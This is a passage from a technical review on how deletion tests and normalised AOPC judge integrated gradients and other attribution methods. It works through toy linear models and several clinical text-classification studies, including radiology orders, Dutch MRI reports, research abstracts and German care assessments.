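A deletion test can mislead even when every shortened text is perfectly ordinary to the model. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two linear models that each take four inputs, which we can think of as the presence or absence of four words:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both give an output of 1 when all four words are present. Each word's true contribution is its weight, so we know the correct attributions exactly. Deleting the words in the correct order gives these results for the AOPC, the average fall in output:

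| Model | Fall after one, two, three and four deletions | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| f₂ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The explanations are equally faithful, yet f₂ scores better on both measures. It puts most of its weight on one word, so its output drops sharply at the first deletion, while f₁ spreads its weight over four words. A hospital that compared the two classifiers this way might wrongly conclude that f₂'s explanations are more trustworthy.

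A perfect ranking on one model can also get the same raw score as a flawed ranking on the other. On f₂, deleting x₄, x₃, x₁ and x₂ in that order gives cumulative falls of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The perfect ranking on f₁ gets the same score, although the ranking on f₂ wrongly puts x₄, worth 0.2, ahead of x₃, worth 0.7.

Trained networks differ at least as much. On short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The maximum also varies from text to text, so an average over a test set combines notes that could have scored high with notes that could not.

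### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score to the range that the model allows on that text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

Their printed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would make every result zero or negative. The calculation here subtracts the lowest, as their algorithm does. On both linear models, the correct ranking now gets a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. The flawed ranking on f₂ gets (0.75 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35), or 0.73.

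Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion. Twelve words can be deleted in 479 million orders, so the team used exhaustive search only on texts of up to 12 words and beam search on longer ones. To find the highest AOPC, the beam search starts with all possible first deletions and keeps the B with the highest values. For each of these, it tries every remaining word as the next deletion, again keeps the B highest, and continues until no words are left. A second search keeps the lowest values instead.

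A search with too narrow a beam can miss words that matter only together. In our three-word note, a search for the highest AOPC with B = 1 deletes "headache" first, because deleting either cancer word alone changes nothing. It ends with an AOPC of 0.4, although the maximum is 0.633. With B = 2, the search also keeps the option of deleting a cancer word first, so it finds the large fall when the other cancer word is deleted too. Repetitive clinical notes may therefore need wide beams.

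Edin and colleagues found that a beam size of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but a set of news articles needed 1,000. They suggest doubling the beam size until the limits stay stable twice in a row. With a beam size of 5, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on a fast graphics processor, which is feasible for a sample of notes but not for every note a hospital processes.

Normalisation changed the order of models much more than the order of attribution methods. For comprehensiveness on the news articles, Kendall's rank correlation between raw and normalised rankings (1 means complete agreement) was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for attribution methods within a model. For sufficiency on long reviews from Yelp, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.97, respectively. A team that only wants to know whether integrated gradients or LIME works better on its own classifier can usually skip the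 normalisation, although none of the twelve models in the study was clinical.

Edin and colleagues list the experiments of Hase and colleagues among eleven studies that compared raw scores across models. After the model was trained on masked text, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 23% to 26% of the best known score. The raw score fell from 16.8 to 12.2 points, which on its own looks like a loss of faithfulness. However, the best known score, which Hase and colleagues found by searching directly for the words whose removal lowered the output most, also fell, from 72.8 to 47.8.

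Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of off-distribution inputs, because the search for the limits uses the same partial texts. It may even favor the strangest of them. Hase and colleagues found it easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with partial texts when the model hadn't been trained on them.

### Controls for each fault

| Possible fault | Control | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
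| The gaps themselves lower the output | Delete low-scoring words of the same kind, in similar phrases | The output falls almost as far |
| The model responds arbitrarily to heavy masking | Run it on a fully masked note | The probability is far from the share of that class in the training data |
| The replacement determines the result | Repeat the test with a second replacement | The attribution methods change order |
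| A retrained model reads the label from the gaps | Train a classifier on the positions of the masks alone | It does better than always guessing the most common class |
| Two models have different limits | Normalise the AOPC | The models change order |
| The beam is too narrow | Double its width | The limits move |

The first control is stricter than the usual one of deleting words in random order, which mostly removes filler words and leaves the sentence easy to follow. Deleting "mets" after "rule out" breaks a phrase, so a fair comparison would delete another noun that leaves an equally obvious gap, such as "headache" after "new". If the predicted probability of metastases falls by 35 points without "mets" and by 5 without "headache", the broken phrase alone can't easily explain the difference.

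The output for the fully masked note also helps to interpret curves that level off early, like those of Miok and colleagues. If the curve flattens well above that output, the remaining words still support the prediction. If it flattens at that output, the model may have no useful words left, or it may have stopped responding to the text. Restoring the top-ranked words to the fully masked note one at a time can help to distinguish these two cases, because a model that still responds to the text should become more confident as the words return.

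## What deletion tests have found in clinical classifiers

At least four teams have deleted the words that integrated gradients ranked highest in medical text and measured the effect on a BERT-type classifier. One team concluded that the scores are valid, and another concluded that the method fails. A third found that it performed as well as SHAP, and a fourth ranked it second, far behind layer-wise relevance propagation. The results conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because the teams ran different tests and compared integrated gradients with different things.

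### Radiology orders at Stanford

Talebi and colleagues started with 119,093 neuroradiology orders placed at Stanford between June 2018 and July 2021. They dropped the hospital's default protocol, "routine brain", and kept the ten most common of the rest, which left 88,052 orders. Nearly two-thirds of these were for brain masses or strokes, so the team repeated orders from the other eight protocols until the classes were about equal. BERT and RoBERTa both reached an F1 score of 0.89, ClinicalBERT 0.91 and BioBERT 0.92.

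For the deletion test, the team removed the four highest-ranked words from each order step by step, and separately the four lowest-ranked. BERT's F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.86 without the lowest-ranked words and to 0.62 without the highest-ranked. The 0.62 most likely reflects deleting a single word, since the article doesn't state the number but reports that each subsequent removal lowered the score further. The other three models gave similar results.

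A fall of 27 points is large for one word, but with an F1 of 0.62, BERT probably still chose the right protocol for more than half of the orders without the highest-scoring word. It is therefore not unusual for the chosen protocol to stay the same when a radiologist deletes the top word from one order.

Deleting the lowest-ranked words serves as a partial control. It also damages the text, but F1 hardly moved, so damage alone can't easily explain the fall to 0.62. However, the lowest-ranked words are probably often fillers such as "with", and the team didn't delete words in random order or remove other medical nouns for comparison. Orders are short, so a random word is more likely to be decisive in an order than in a long discharge summary, and random deletion might have lowered F1 by a good deal more than three points.

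The article gives neither the baseline input nor the number of steps. Talebi, Tong and Mofrad posted an earlier version in 2023, *Exploring the Performance and Explainability of BERT for Medical Image Protocol Assignment*, which also omits the number of steps. It mentions a "blank" baseline but does not specify the embeddings. In that version, a word split into pieces gets the score of the piece with the largest absolute value. Like the mean, this rule does not preserve completeness, and when the pieces have opposite signs, the word takes the sign of the largest piece.

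The test supports the claim that words at the top of the ranking matter more to BERT's choice than words at the bottom, on average over many orders. Talebi and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling the result strong evidence that the scores accurately reflect each word's influence. The test didn't check the size of the scores or the order of the words in between. It also didn't include another attribution method, so the plain gradient might have done just as well.

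### The Stanford radiologist's words

The team also compared BERT's important words with those of one radiologist, who rated each word in an order 1 for a strong influence on the choice of protocol, 0.5 for a slight influence and 0 for none. They averaged these ratings for each protocol. For BERT, they averaged the attributions, dropped words that appeared in fewer than three orders and took the top five.

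For brain masses, the radiologist's and BERT's lists shared the most common terms, such as "mets". Only the radiologist's list had "cyberknife", a system for delivering focused radiation, while BERT's had "post", "stereo" and "treatment", which also point to earlier treatment of a tumour. BERT's list also included "rule" and "date", which the team attributed to bias. For seizures, both lists included "visualase", a laser treatment for epilepsy, but BERT's lacked "hippocampus" and "temporal lobe". For strokes, BERT's list lacked the symptoms and the abbreviation "cva" (cerebrovascular accident).

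Talebi and colleagues conclude that BERT failed to recognise these terms, but their absence from a top-five list is weak evidence for that, because a word ranked sixth would also be absent. The team already had a better method, which was to delete "cva" from every stroke order that contains it and count the changed predictions, then do the same with "rule" in the brain-mass orders. That would have shown whether BERT ignores "cva" and relies on "rule".

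Their error analysis has the same problem. They attribute 15% of BERT's mistakes to not considering the patient's age. In one example, BERT chose the seizure protocol for a patient over 50, although a brain tumour was the more likely cause of seizures at that age, and the team writes that the model ignored the age. Changing the age in the order and running the model again would test this directly. Another 28% of the mistakes are "flagrant" errors, which include cases where the order of word importance made no sense. However, a faulty attribution can also produce an implausible ranking.

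### Five words from a multiple sclerosis report

Rietberg, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal*, reached the opposite conclusion about integrated gradients. They classified 823 Dutch MRI reports for patients with multiple sclerosis by the reason for the scan: 271 were for diagnosis, 531 were to follow the disease's progression and 21 were to watch for complications. They fine-tuned two general Dutch models, BERTje and RobBERT, and a medical one, MedRoBERTa.nl.

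For every report, the team used SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients separately to select the five words most important to the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. They then ran the model on those five words alone, and again on the report without them. Always guessing "progression" would give an accuracy of 0.65.

| Model and its accuracy on full reports | Method | Only the five words | Without the five words |
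| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTje, 0.90 | SHAP | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| | LIME | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| RobBERT, 0.87 | SHAP | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | LIME | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| MedRoBERTa.nl, 0.89 | SHAP | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| | LIME | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Integrated gradients performed worst with every model when only the five words selected by each method were kept. With its words, BERTje scored just four points above always guessing the same class, while with SHAP's words it scored almost as well as with the full report. Rietberg and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients fails to identify the words that matter for the decision. Their figures support this as a claim about whether the selected words are sufficient for the decision.

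The deletion results, which measure comprehensiveness, reverse the order of the methods. Integrated gradients ranked first on all three models, LIME second and SHAP last. BERTje lost 17 points (about 140 of the 823 reports) without the words from integrated gradients, but only three points (about 25 reports) without SHAP's words. RobBERT lost 14 points without the words from integrated gradients and none without SHAP's. For MedRoBERTa.nl, the losses were nine points and one point.

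Rietberg and colleagues treat the deletion results as further evidence against the method, because accuracy is higher when the words it selects are removed than when only those words are kept. But this difference mostly reflects how much text is left, since one condition keeps five words and the other keeps the whole report except those five. Comparing methods is more useful because each removes the same number of words.

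SHAP's results also partly make up for the lack of a random control. RobBERT lost no accuracy when the team deleted SHAP's five words, so the number of words deleted can't alone explain the 14 points it lost with integrated gradients. But if integrated gradients picked words that recur throughout a report and the software deleted every occurrence, it would have removed more text than it did for SHAP. The team doesn't report how it handled repeated words.

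Off-distribution inputs are less of a concern here than usual because the team removed stop words, punctuation and numbers before training and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. The models never saw ordinary sentences, so deleting words leaves no grammatical gap. An input of five isolated words is still far shorter than a normal report, but the models handled SHAP's five words well.

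It is harder to explain why, for SHAP and LIME, accuracy with only the five words is within 0.02 of accuracy without them on all three models, even though the two inputs share none of the selected words. Redundancy in the reports could explain this for SHAP, because both accuracies are close to the accuracy on full reports. For LIME, both accuracies drop by a similar amount, which may be a coincidence. The team has published its code, so others could investigate.

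For integrated gradients, the article doesn't report the baseline input, the number of steps or the rule for combining word pieces, so the poor result on sufficiency could come from the method or from how the team ran it.

### How the Dutch radiologist rated the words

A radiologist marked the words that had helped label a subset of 51 reports, then judged the words the three methods had selected. "Baseline" counted as valid for a diagnostic scan, while "MRI" was spurious because every report is about an MRI. The team scaled each report's five scores to add up to 1 and calculated the share that went to each kind of word.

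On BERTje, SHAP assigned 56% of its total attribution to valid or possibly valid words, compared with 54% for LIME and 28% for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients assigned another 32% to words on the spurious list, compared with 5% for SHAP.

Results from the other models make this look less like a general weakness. On RobBERT, 62% of the weight from integrated gradients went to words the radiologist hadn't rated. Of the remaining weight, 76% went to words rated valid or possibly valid, almost the same as SHAP's 77%. On BERTje, the shares were 41% for integrated gradients and 86% for SHAP, and on MedRoBERTa.nl they were 51% and 72%. Yet RobBERT did no better than BERTje when given only the words selected by integrated gradients, so the radiologist's approval evidently didn't track whether the words were sufficient for classification.

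BERTje may also rely on words that no radiologist would use, and its 17-point loss when those words were deleted gives this some support. Rietberg and colleagues wanted to judge the models' reliability by how well the explanations matched the radiologist's reasoning, and they used SHAP and LIME because these had done better on the keep-only test. That choice is reasonable for finding words that are enough for the prediction, but it could miss a spurious word that affects the prediction only in combination with others.

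### Equal scores for different rankings

Zhou and colleagues tested integrated gradients on research abstracts rather than patient notes. Their BioLinkBERT model classifies medical studies by whether they are methodologically rigorous. They chose 200 studies, 20 from each tenth of the model's probability scale, so uncertain cases are much more common than in normal use. The model classified 70.5% of the sample correctly, compared with 87.9% of the full validation set.

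The researchers ran integrated gradients for 30 steps from a baseline made entirely of PAD tokens, and compared it with a version of SHAP that scores groups of neighbouring tokens. As a third explainer, they used GPT-4o, which they prompted to mask tokens, examine BioLinkBERT's outputs and work out a score for each token. In one version they gave GPT-4o the tokens themselves, and in the other only their position numbers.

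The measure was the team's sign-aware AOPC, which scores supporting and opposing tokens separately.

| Explainer | All tokens | Supporting tokens | Opposing tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o with tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o with positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |

Because of how the team chose the sample, the average starting probability is close to 0.5. Even a perfect ranking of supporting tokens therefore couldn't lower it by much more than 0.5 on average, and a score of 0.326 is a good share of that.

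The study has no random control, but GPT-4o's scores come close to being one because they barely correlate with those of the other two methods. Masking the tokens that GPT-4o labelled as opposing lowered the probability of rigour by 0.021, when it should have raised it. Masking the supporting tokens lowered it too. This supports the idea that masking almost any token lowers BioLinkBERT's probability of rigour, which would make rankings of supporting tokens look better than they are and rankings of opposing tokens look worse.

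The baseline may bias the results in the same direction. Its rigour probability is 11.7%, well below the 41.5% of sampled studies that were rigorous, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this may inflate the scores of tokens that support a rigorous rating. Consistent with this, integrated gradients beat SHAP on supporting tokens and lost to it on opposing ones.

Integrated gradients and SHAP had almost identical overall scores, but they often scored individual tokens differently. Across all 80,901 tokens, their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.367 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.275. Both methods picked out words about study design, such as "cohort", "pilot" and "blind", which match the criteria human appraisers use.

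Two different rankings can get the same AOPC if both place a few decisive tokens near the top. Abstracts in the sample average about 400 tokens, and once the probability has dropped to its floor, the order of the remaining tokens hardly affects AOPC but still counts fully towards the rank correlation. The SHAP scores are also coarse, because SHAP used only 86 altered copies of a 512-token text. That is too few to measure every token separately, so many neighbouring tokens must have shared a score. On this evidence, a reader deciding which abstracts to trust can treat the two methods as equals, but the choice of method can change whether a particular word appears to have mattered.

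GPT-4o's low AOPC is limited evidence about deletion. GPT-4o first masked each token individually and defined importance as the change in probability, so it could have ranked every token by those changes alone. The team attributes the low AOPC to GPT-4o's difficulty in combining the results, which is plausible, but they don't report the AOPC of the single-token deletions, so we can't tell how much GPT-4o lowered its score by departing from that ranking. The process also cost about a dollar per abstract, and integrated gradients was the fastest of the methods.

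### A clinical test with a random control

*Explaining care need assessment surveys* (Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues, 2025) included the random-order curve missing from the other three studies. The researchers used 72,680 German applications for long-term care benefits and trained a medical BERT model to predict the care level assessors had assigned. The notes averaged about 1,500 tokens, so the model processed them in overlapping 512-token segments and combined the results. Its F1 score was 0.85 with the care levels merged into three classes.

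The team removed tokens one at a time in the order given by each attribution method and tracked F1. F1 fell fastest, by a wide margin, with layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated gradients came second, ahead of random order, attention weights and a method that multiplies gradients by activations. Once all tokens were removed, F1 was about 0.35 for every ordering, which the team attributes to text length, the only clue left.

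They then built a single list of important phrases for the whole dataset, because they wanted to learn what determines the need for care. They discarded negative scores and gave extra weight to phrases that mattered for only one area of life, such as mobility or cognition. When they deleted tokens from 500 test notes in the order of this list, the version built with integrated gradients did about as well as random order.

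Human ratings of the phrases did not reflect this result. One author judged 140 top phrases per method and found that 87% of those from integrated gradients belonged to the right area of life, compared with 86% for relevance propagation, a difference of about one phrase. A reader will accept "Short-term memory patchy" as a phrase about cognitive skills whether or not the model's prediction depends on it. Şerbetci and colleagues note the discrepancy between the human ratings and the deletion results.

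The results for single notes and for the overall list are compatible, because a word can matter in the note where it received a high score and have little effect elsewhere. Studies that publish only averaged word lists therefore can't rely on good deletion results from single notes to validate those lists.

### Noise instead of deletion

In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) also tested integrated gradients on clinical text, but they added a little random noise to the embeddings instead of deleting words. They trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, to predict death in hospital from admission notes in MIMIC-III. They used the noise to measure infidelity, where lower is better. On 100 notes, integrated gradients scored 0.034 and the plain gradient 0.064.

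They also measured how much the scores move when the text changes slightly. They made 15 copies of each of 35 notes and replaced about a tenth of the tokens with close neighbours in the embedding space. The largest change in scores relative to the change in input averaged 21.5 for integrated gradients and 32.8 for the plain gradient. Both tests therefore favour integrated gradients on BigBird. Neither test shows what the model does when a word is missing, because noise shifts embeddings without removing any.

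Naylor and colleagues also compare BigBird with simpler models, whose explanations had much lower infidelity (0.0018 for logistic regression with SHAP, for example). The comparison is weak because the size of the noise depended on how each model represents text. SHAP's approximation of the logistic regression also scored slightly better than the exact contributions of the model's words, which the team calls counterintuitive. Lower infidelity in this set-up therefore does not reliably indicate a more accurate explanation.

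Deletion can also be informative without an attribution method. *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes a classifier that screens patient records for signs of cancer progression. Removing the word "progression" near the start of one record lowered the predicted probability from above 0.99 to below 0.01. In another record, removing only the first two of six occurrences lowered it from 0.99 to 0.08. A test that deletes only the last occurrence might find no effect, so reports should specify which occurrences the test removed.

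### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Deleted | Compared with | Baseline input and steps | Team's verdict on integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talebi and colleagues, MRI orders | Up to four words from each end of the ranking | Lowest-ranked words | "Blank"; steps not stated | Valid |
| Rietberg and colleagues, MRI reports | Five words at once | SHAP and LIME | Not stated | Fails |
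| Zhou and colleagues, research abstracts | Supporting and opposing tokens in turn | SHAP and GPT-4o | PAD; 30 steps | Level with SHAP |
| Şerbetci and colleagues, care assessments | All tokens in turn | Random order and three other methods | Not stated | Distant second |

In all four studies, removing the words that integrated gradients ranked highest degraded the classifier's output more than removing the words chosen by at least one comparison ranking. This held for short orders, long assessments, three languages and several BERT-type models. It is fair evidence that integrated gradients finds words these models use, but not that it is the best method for finding them, because relevance propagation did much better in the only study that included it.

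The choice of test explains the sharpest conflict. Talebi and colleagues only deleted words, while Rietberg and colleagues gave most weight to a test that kept only the top words. On deletion alone, the Dutch results would have supported the Stanford team's conclusion. We don't know how the Stanford model would have performed with only its top words, so the two teams may have observed the same behaviour with different tests.

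How good integrated gradients looks in a deletion test depends partly on the comparison. It looks strong compared with deleting the lowest-ranked words or using GPT-4o's near-arbitrary scores, but mediocre compared with relevance propagation. If Şerbetci and colleagues had compared it only with deleting words in random order, as many deletion tests do, they would have reported a success.

Differences in the calculation may explain some of the rest, but readers can't check this from the articles. Only Zhou and colleagues give both the baseline and the number of steps, and none of the four main articles reports a completeness gap. Thirty steps may or may not be enough for BioLinkBERT. This matters most for Rietberg and colleagues' weak keep-only result, because a sum with too few steps can put the wrong words in the top five, and the model was given only those five words.

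## Why integrated gradients and deletion disagree

Integrated gradients and single-word deletion can rank the words of a note in opposite orders, even with a sensible baseline input and plenty of steps, because they measure different things. Integrated gradients takes the difference in output between the baseline input and the note and divides all of it among the words. Single-word deletion measures how much the output changes when one word is removed and the rest of the note is kept, and these changes can add up to much less or much more than the total difference.

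### Words that duplicate each other

In the three-word note, either "metastases" or "mets" is enough to raise the output by 0.9, and "headache" adds 0.1. Integrated gradients gives the three words scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Deleting either "metastases" or "mets" alone changes nothing because the other is still there. Single-word deletion therefore gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, ranking "headache" first, while integrated gradients ranks it last. The deletion scores add up to only 0.1, although the three words together raise the output from 0 to 1.

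Integrated gradients does better under cumulative deletion here. Deleting words in the order given by integrated gradients yields a comprehensiveness of 0.633, while the order from single-word deletion yields 0.4, less than the average for random order. But the zeros from single-word deletion are still correct measurements. A physician can conclude from them that leaving out "mets" would not have changed the choice of protocol, but they would mislead a developer who wants to know what kind of evidence the prediction rests on.

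### Words that count only together

Now suppose the model responds to the cancer words only when both are present, so that F = 0.9x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as before. Single-word deletion gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, because deleting either cancer word removes their entire joint effect. These scores add up to 1.9, nearly twice the total difference in output. The table also includes the case in which the two words contribute independently.

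| How the cancer words combine | Integrated gradients | Single-word deletion | Sum of deletion scores | Comprehensiveness, in the order of integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.633 |
| Independent | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.783 |
| Both needed | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.933 |

Someone who sees only the scores from integrated gradients can't tell these models apart. All three functions have the form

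F = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b·x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

where a₁ and a₂ are the effects of each cancer word on its own and b is the interaction, the extra effect of having both. It is −0.9 when either word is enough, 0 when they are independent and 0.9 when the model needs both. Deleting the first word removes a₁ + b. On the straight path from the baseline, the gradient for that word is a₁ + bα, which averages a₁ + b/2. Integrated gradients thus splits the interaction equally between the two words, while single-word deletion charges all of it to each of them. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), which compares several attribution methods, likewise notes that integrated gradients divides the change in output among features without separating out the interactions.

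Deleting the words as a pair recovers b:

b = (fall without word 1) + (fall without word 2) − (fall without both)

Removing both cancer words lowers the output by 0.9 in all three models. The formula gives b = 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for the first model and b = 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9 for the last. A negative b suggests that the two words duplicate each other, and a positive b suggests that the prediction depends on having both, at least when both words support the prediction. A 400-token note has 79,800 pairs, too many to test routinely, but the ten top-ranked words form only 45.

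### Repetition, abbreviations and negation

Clinical notes repeat findings, so a discharge summary may name the same diagnosis in the history, the hospital course and the final list. If a finding appears k times and any one mention is enough for 0.9 of the output, integrated gradients gives each mention 0.9/k. With six mentions each gets 0.15, and with ten each gets 0.09, which is less than a "headache" that scores 0.10. Repetition therefore lowers integrated gradients scores gradually, whereas single-word deletion gives each mention zero as soon as there are two. Adding up the integrated gradients scores of all mentions restores the 0.9. Zafar and colleagues raise a related complaint that many highlighted tokens may be duplicates or synonyms, which makes the explanation harder to read.

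When a note gives an abbreviation beside its full term, the two are duplicates, but the words of the full term count only in combination. Suppose a note contains "heart failure (HF)" and the model outputs 1 if it finds either "HF" or both words of the full term. Deleting any one of the three words leaves the output at 1, while deleting "HF" and "heart" together brings it to 0. Integrated gradients gives "HF" 0.67 and "heart" and "failure" 0.17 each, although the abbreviation and the full term are interchangeable to the model. The abbreviation scores higher because it is sufficient by itself, while each word of the full term has an effect only when the other is present.

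Negation can lead integrated gradients to give a positive score to a finding that the patient doesn't have. Suppose "metastases" raises the logit of a cancer code by 0.8 and "no" in front of it cancels the increase. For the phrase "no metastases", integrated gradients gives "metastases" +0.4 and "no" −0.4. Deleting only "metastases" doesn't change the logit, so its deletion score is 0. Deleting only "no" raises the logit by 0.8, so its deletion score is −0.8. A clinician who sees "metastases" highlighted as evidence for cancer may think that the model missed the negation, even though the model handled it correctly. The two methods agree on the phrase as a whole, because the integrated gradients scores add up to 0 and deleting both words doesn't change the logit.

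### Different baselines and different outputs

Some disagreements arise because the two calculations use different replacements for a word. In the earlier example of a model that adds a fixed amount to the logit for each word, one baseline token gave "headache" an integrated gradients score of −0.7, although the word adds 0.1. If the deletion test replaces the word with a zero vector that adds nothing, the logit falls by 0.1, so the two methods give the word opposite signs. Using the same replacement in both calculations removes the conflict.

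*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that if a model depends on only one feature, any method that is complete and gives zero to irrelevant features must give that feature the whole change in output between the baseline and the input. If the method is also linear, the same holds for sums of such models. Integrated gradients must therefore match single-word deletion when words don't interact and both methods use the same replacement and measure the same output. If the replacement and output are the same but the scores still differ, the cause is either interaction between words or numerical error in the integral.

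In the study by Zhou and colleagues, integrated gradients started from a baseline of PAD tokens, but the function that GPT-4o called replaced words with MASK to test them. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the two sets of scores, though GPT-4o's poor deletion results suggest that it isn't the main reason. The team also computed SHAP on logits, which affects any comparison with a test that measures probabilities, especially when the model is nearly certain.

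Deleting a word can also change the output just by leaving a gap or shifting the later words, and neither affects the scores from integrated gradients.

### Thinly spread importance

In a long note, the evidence may consist of many weak signs. Suppose that 40 words each add 0.2 to the logit of a diagnosis code, for a total of 8, and that the blank baseline has a logit of 0. A sigmoid turns these logits into probabilities of 99.97% for the note and 50% for the baseline. Integrated gradients on the probability gives each word an equal share of the difference, about 1.2 percentage points, but deleting any one word lowers the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points.

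Cumulative deletion also lowers the probability slowly at first. The probability is still 98.2% after 20 deletions and 88.1% after 30. A reader who stopped after deleting the top ten words would conclude that the scores were wrong, but the scores correctly show that all 40 words contribute equally. The words don't interact in the logit, where both methods give each word 0.2. The sigmoid creates the redundancy, because the first few words are enough to bring the probability close to 100%.

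Deleting whole sentences is a better test for such a note, since each deletion removes a larger share of the evidence. Each sentence's attribution is then the sum of its token scores. Zafar and colleagues point out that these sums rest on the common assumption that features are independent, so words that interact across sentences can still make the two methods disagree.

### Cancellation and near-ties

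A deletion test can also miss important words when their effects cancel. If "mets" raises the probability by 0.3 and "migraine" lowers it by 0.3, a ranking by absolute score may put both at the top. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting either one alone changes it by 0.3.

With integrated gradients, a word's effects can cancel along the path. In "history of breast cancer", for example, "history" might lower a scan protocol's logit by 0.4 in an otherwise blank note, where it suggests an old problem rather than active disease, but raise it by 0.4 in the full note, where "cancer" makes it a reason to scan for metastases. Integrated gradients averages the two effects and gives the word a score of 0. Single-word deletion measures only the effect in the full note and gives it 0.4. A zero score from integrated gradients therefore doesn't prove that the word had no effect on the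 model's output.

Other disagreements concern only the order of words with almost equal scores. "Metastases" and "mets" tie at 0.45, so their order is arbitrary. In a long note, hundreds of tokens may have scores close to zero, and a small numerical error can reorder them. This may partly explain why integrated gradients and SHAP correlated weakly in Zhou and colleagues' study despite nearly equal AOPC.

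Zafar and colleagues tested how stable rankings were across two BERT classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The top quarter of sentences overlapped more between the two models than the top quarter of tokens did. Near-ties among tokens could explain some of this, but so could real differences between the models.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

A trained classifier might behave better than these examples, which are small enough to calculate by hand. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the scores of a complete and linear method can't guarantee that it does.

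They imagine a user who looks at a feature's score and has to choose between two descriptions of how the output responds when that feature changes a little, for example that it rises or that it falls. They judge the user's rule by its sensitivity and specificity, as in a diagnostic test, for whichever models in the class make the rule do worst. The result is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives a specificity of 1 − sensitivity, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than chance.

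The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. In the one-feature case, the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and we care about values between 0.9 and 1.1. Over that range, model A's output rises linearly from 0.9 to 1.1 and model B's falls linearly from 1.1 to 0.9, so both output 1 at the input. Between 0.9 and the baseline, each model follows a straight line down to an output of 0.55. By completeness, both models give the feature a score of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, even though raising the feature near the input raises A's output and lowers B's. We could produce any other score by choosing a different baseline output. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

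The theorem has three conditions. The inputs must vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. The class of models must include piecewise linear functions like those above, as the class of ordinary neural networks does. BERT embeddings meet the first condition. The proof also covers groups of features, such as the 768 numbers that represent one token.

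The theorem does not apply to deletion tests that replace a word with its baseline embedding, because the change reaches the baseline and so violates the second condition. The three models in the table above show that, even in this case, integrated gradients can give the same scores to models that respond differently to deletion.

Bilodeau and colleagues examined how often the scores mislead in practice, which a worst-case theorem doesn't show. For a simple family of one-variable models with randomly drawn coefficients, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used attribution scores to predict the effect of moving one feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case.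 The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. These experiments don't give an error rate for clinical text classifiers, because none of the datasets contained text and nudging one pixel is a much smaller change than deleting a word.

The theorem doesn't rule out reliable scores when more is known about the model. For example, the scores are exact for a linear model. The theorem also doesn't rule out testing a model directly by changing the input and running it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that this could take roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels, because a small change to a pixel can take many values. Deleting one word with one chosen replacement takes a single run. That run shows what the classifier would do without "mets", and no attribution score can answer that question better.

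One way around the theorem is to drop its axioms. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking directly to preserve a language model's behaviour with as few parts as possible. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply because adding a constant to every score leaves the learned order unchanged, and because the user chooses what to optimise. But their method ranks a model's internal components, not the words of a text, and a method still needs evidence that it works even if the theorem doesn't apply to it.

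### Why a better complete method won't remove the conflict

A result in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) suggests that a better formula would not remove the disagreement. The paper studies piecewise-linear models and proves that no method can, in general, give scores that are complete and also depend only on which linear piece the input falls in, as the plain gradient does. A complete method has to account for the whole distance from the baseline, so it can't also describe only how the model behaves around the note.

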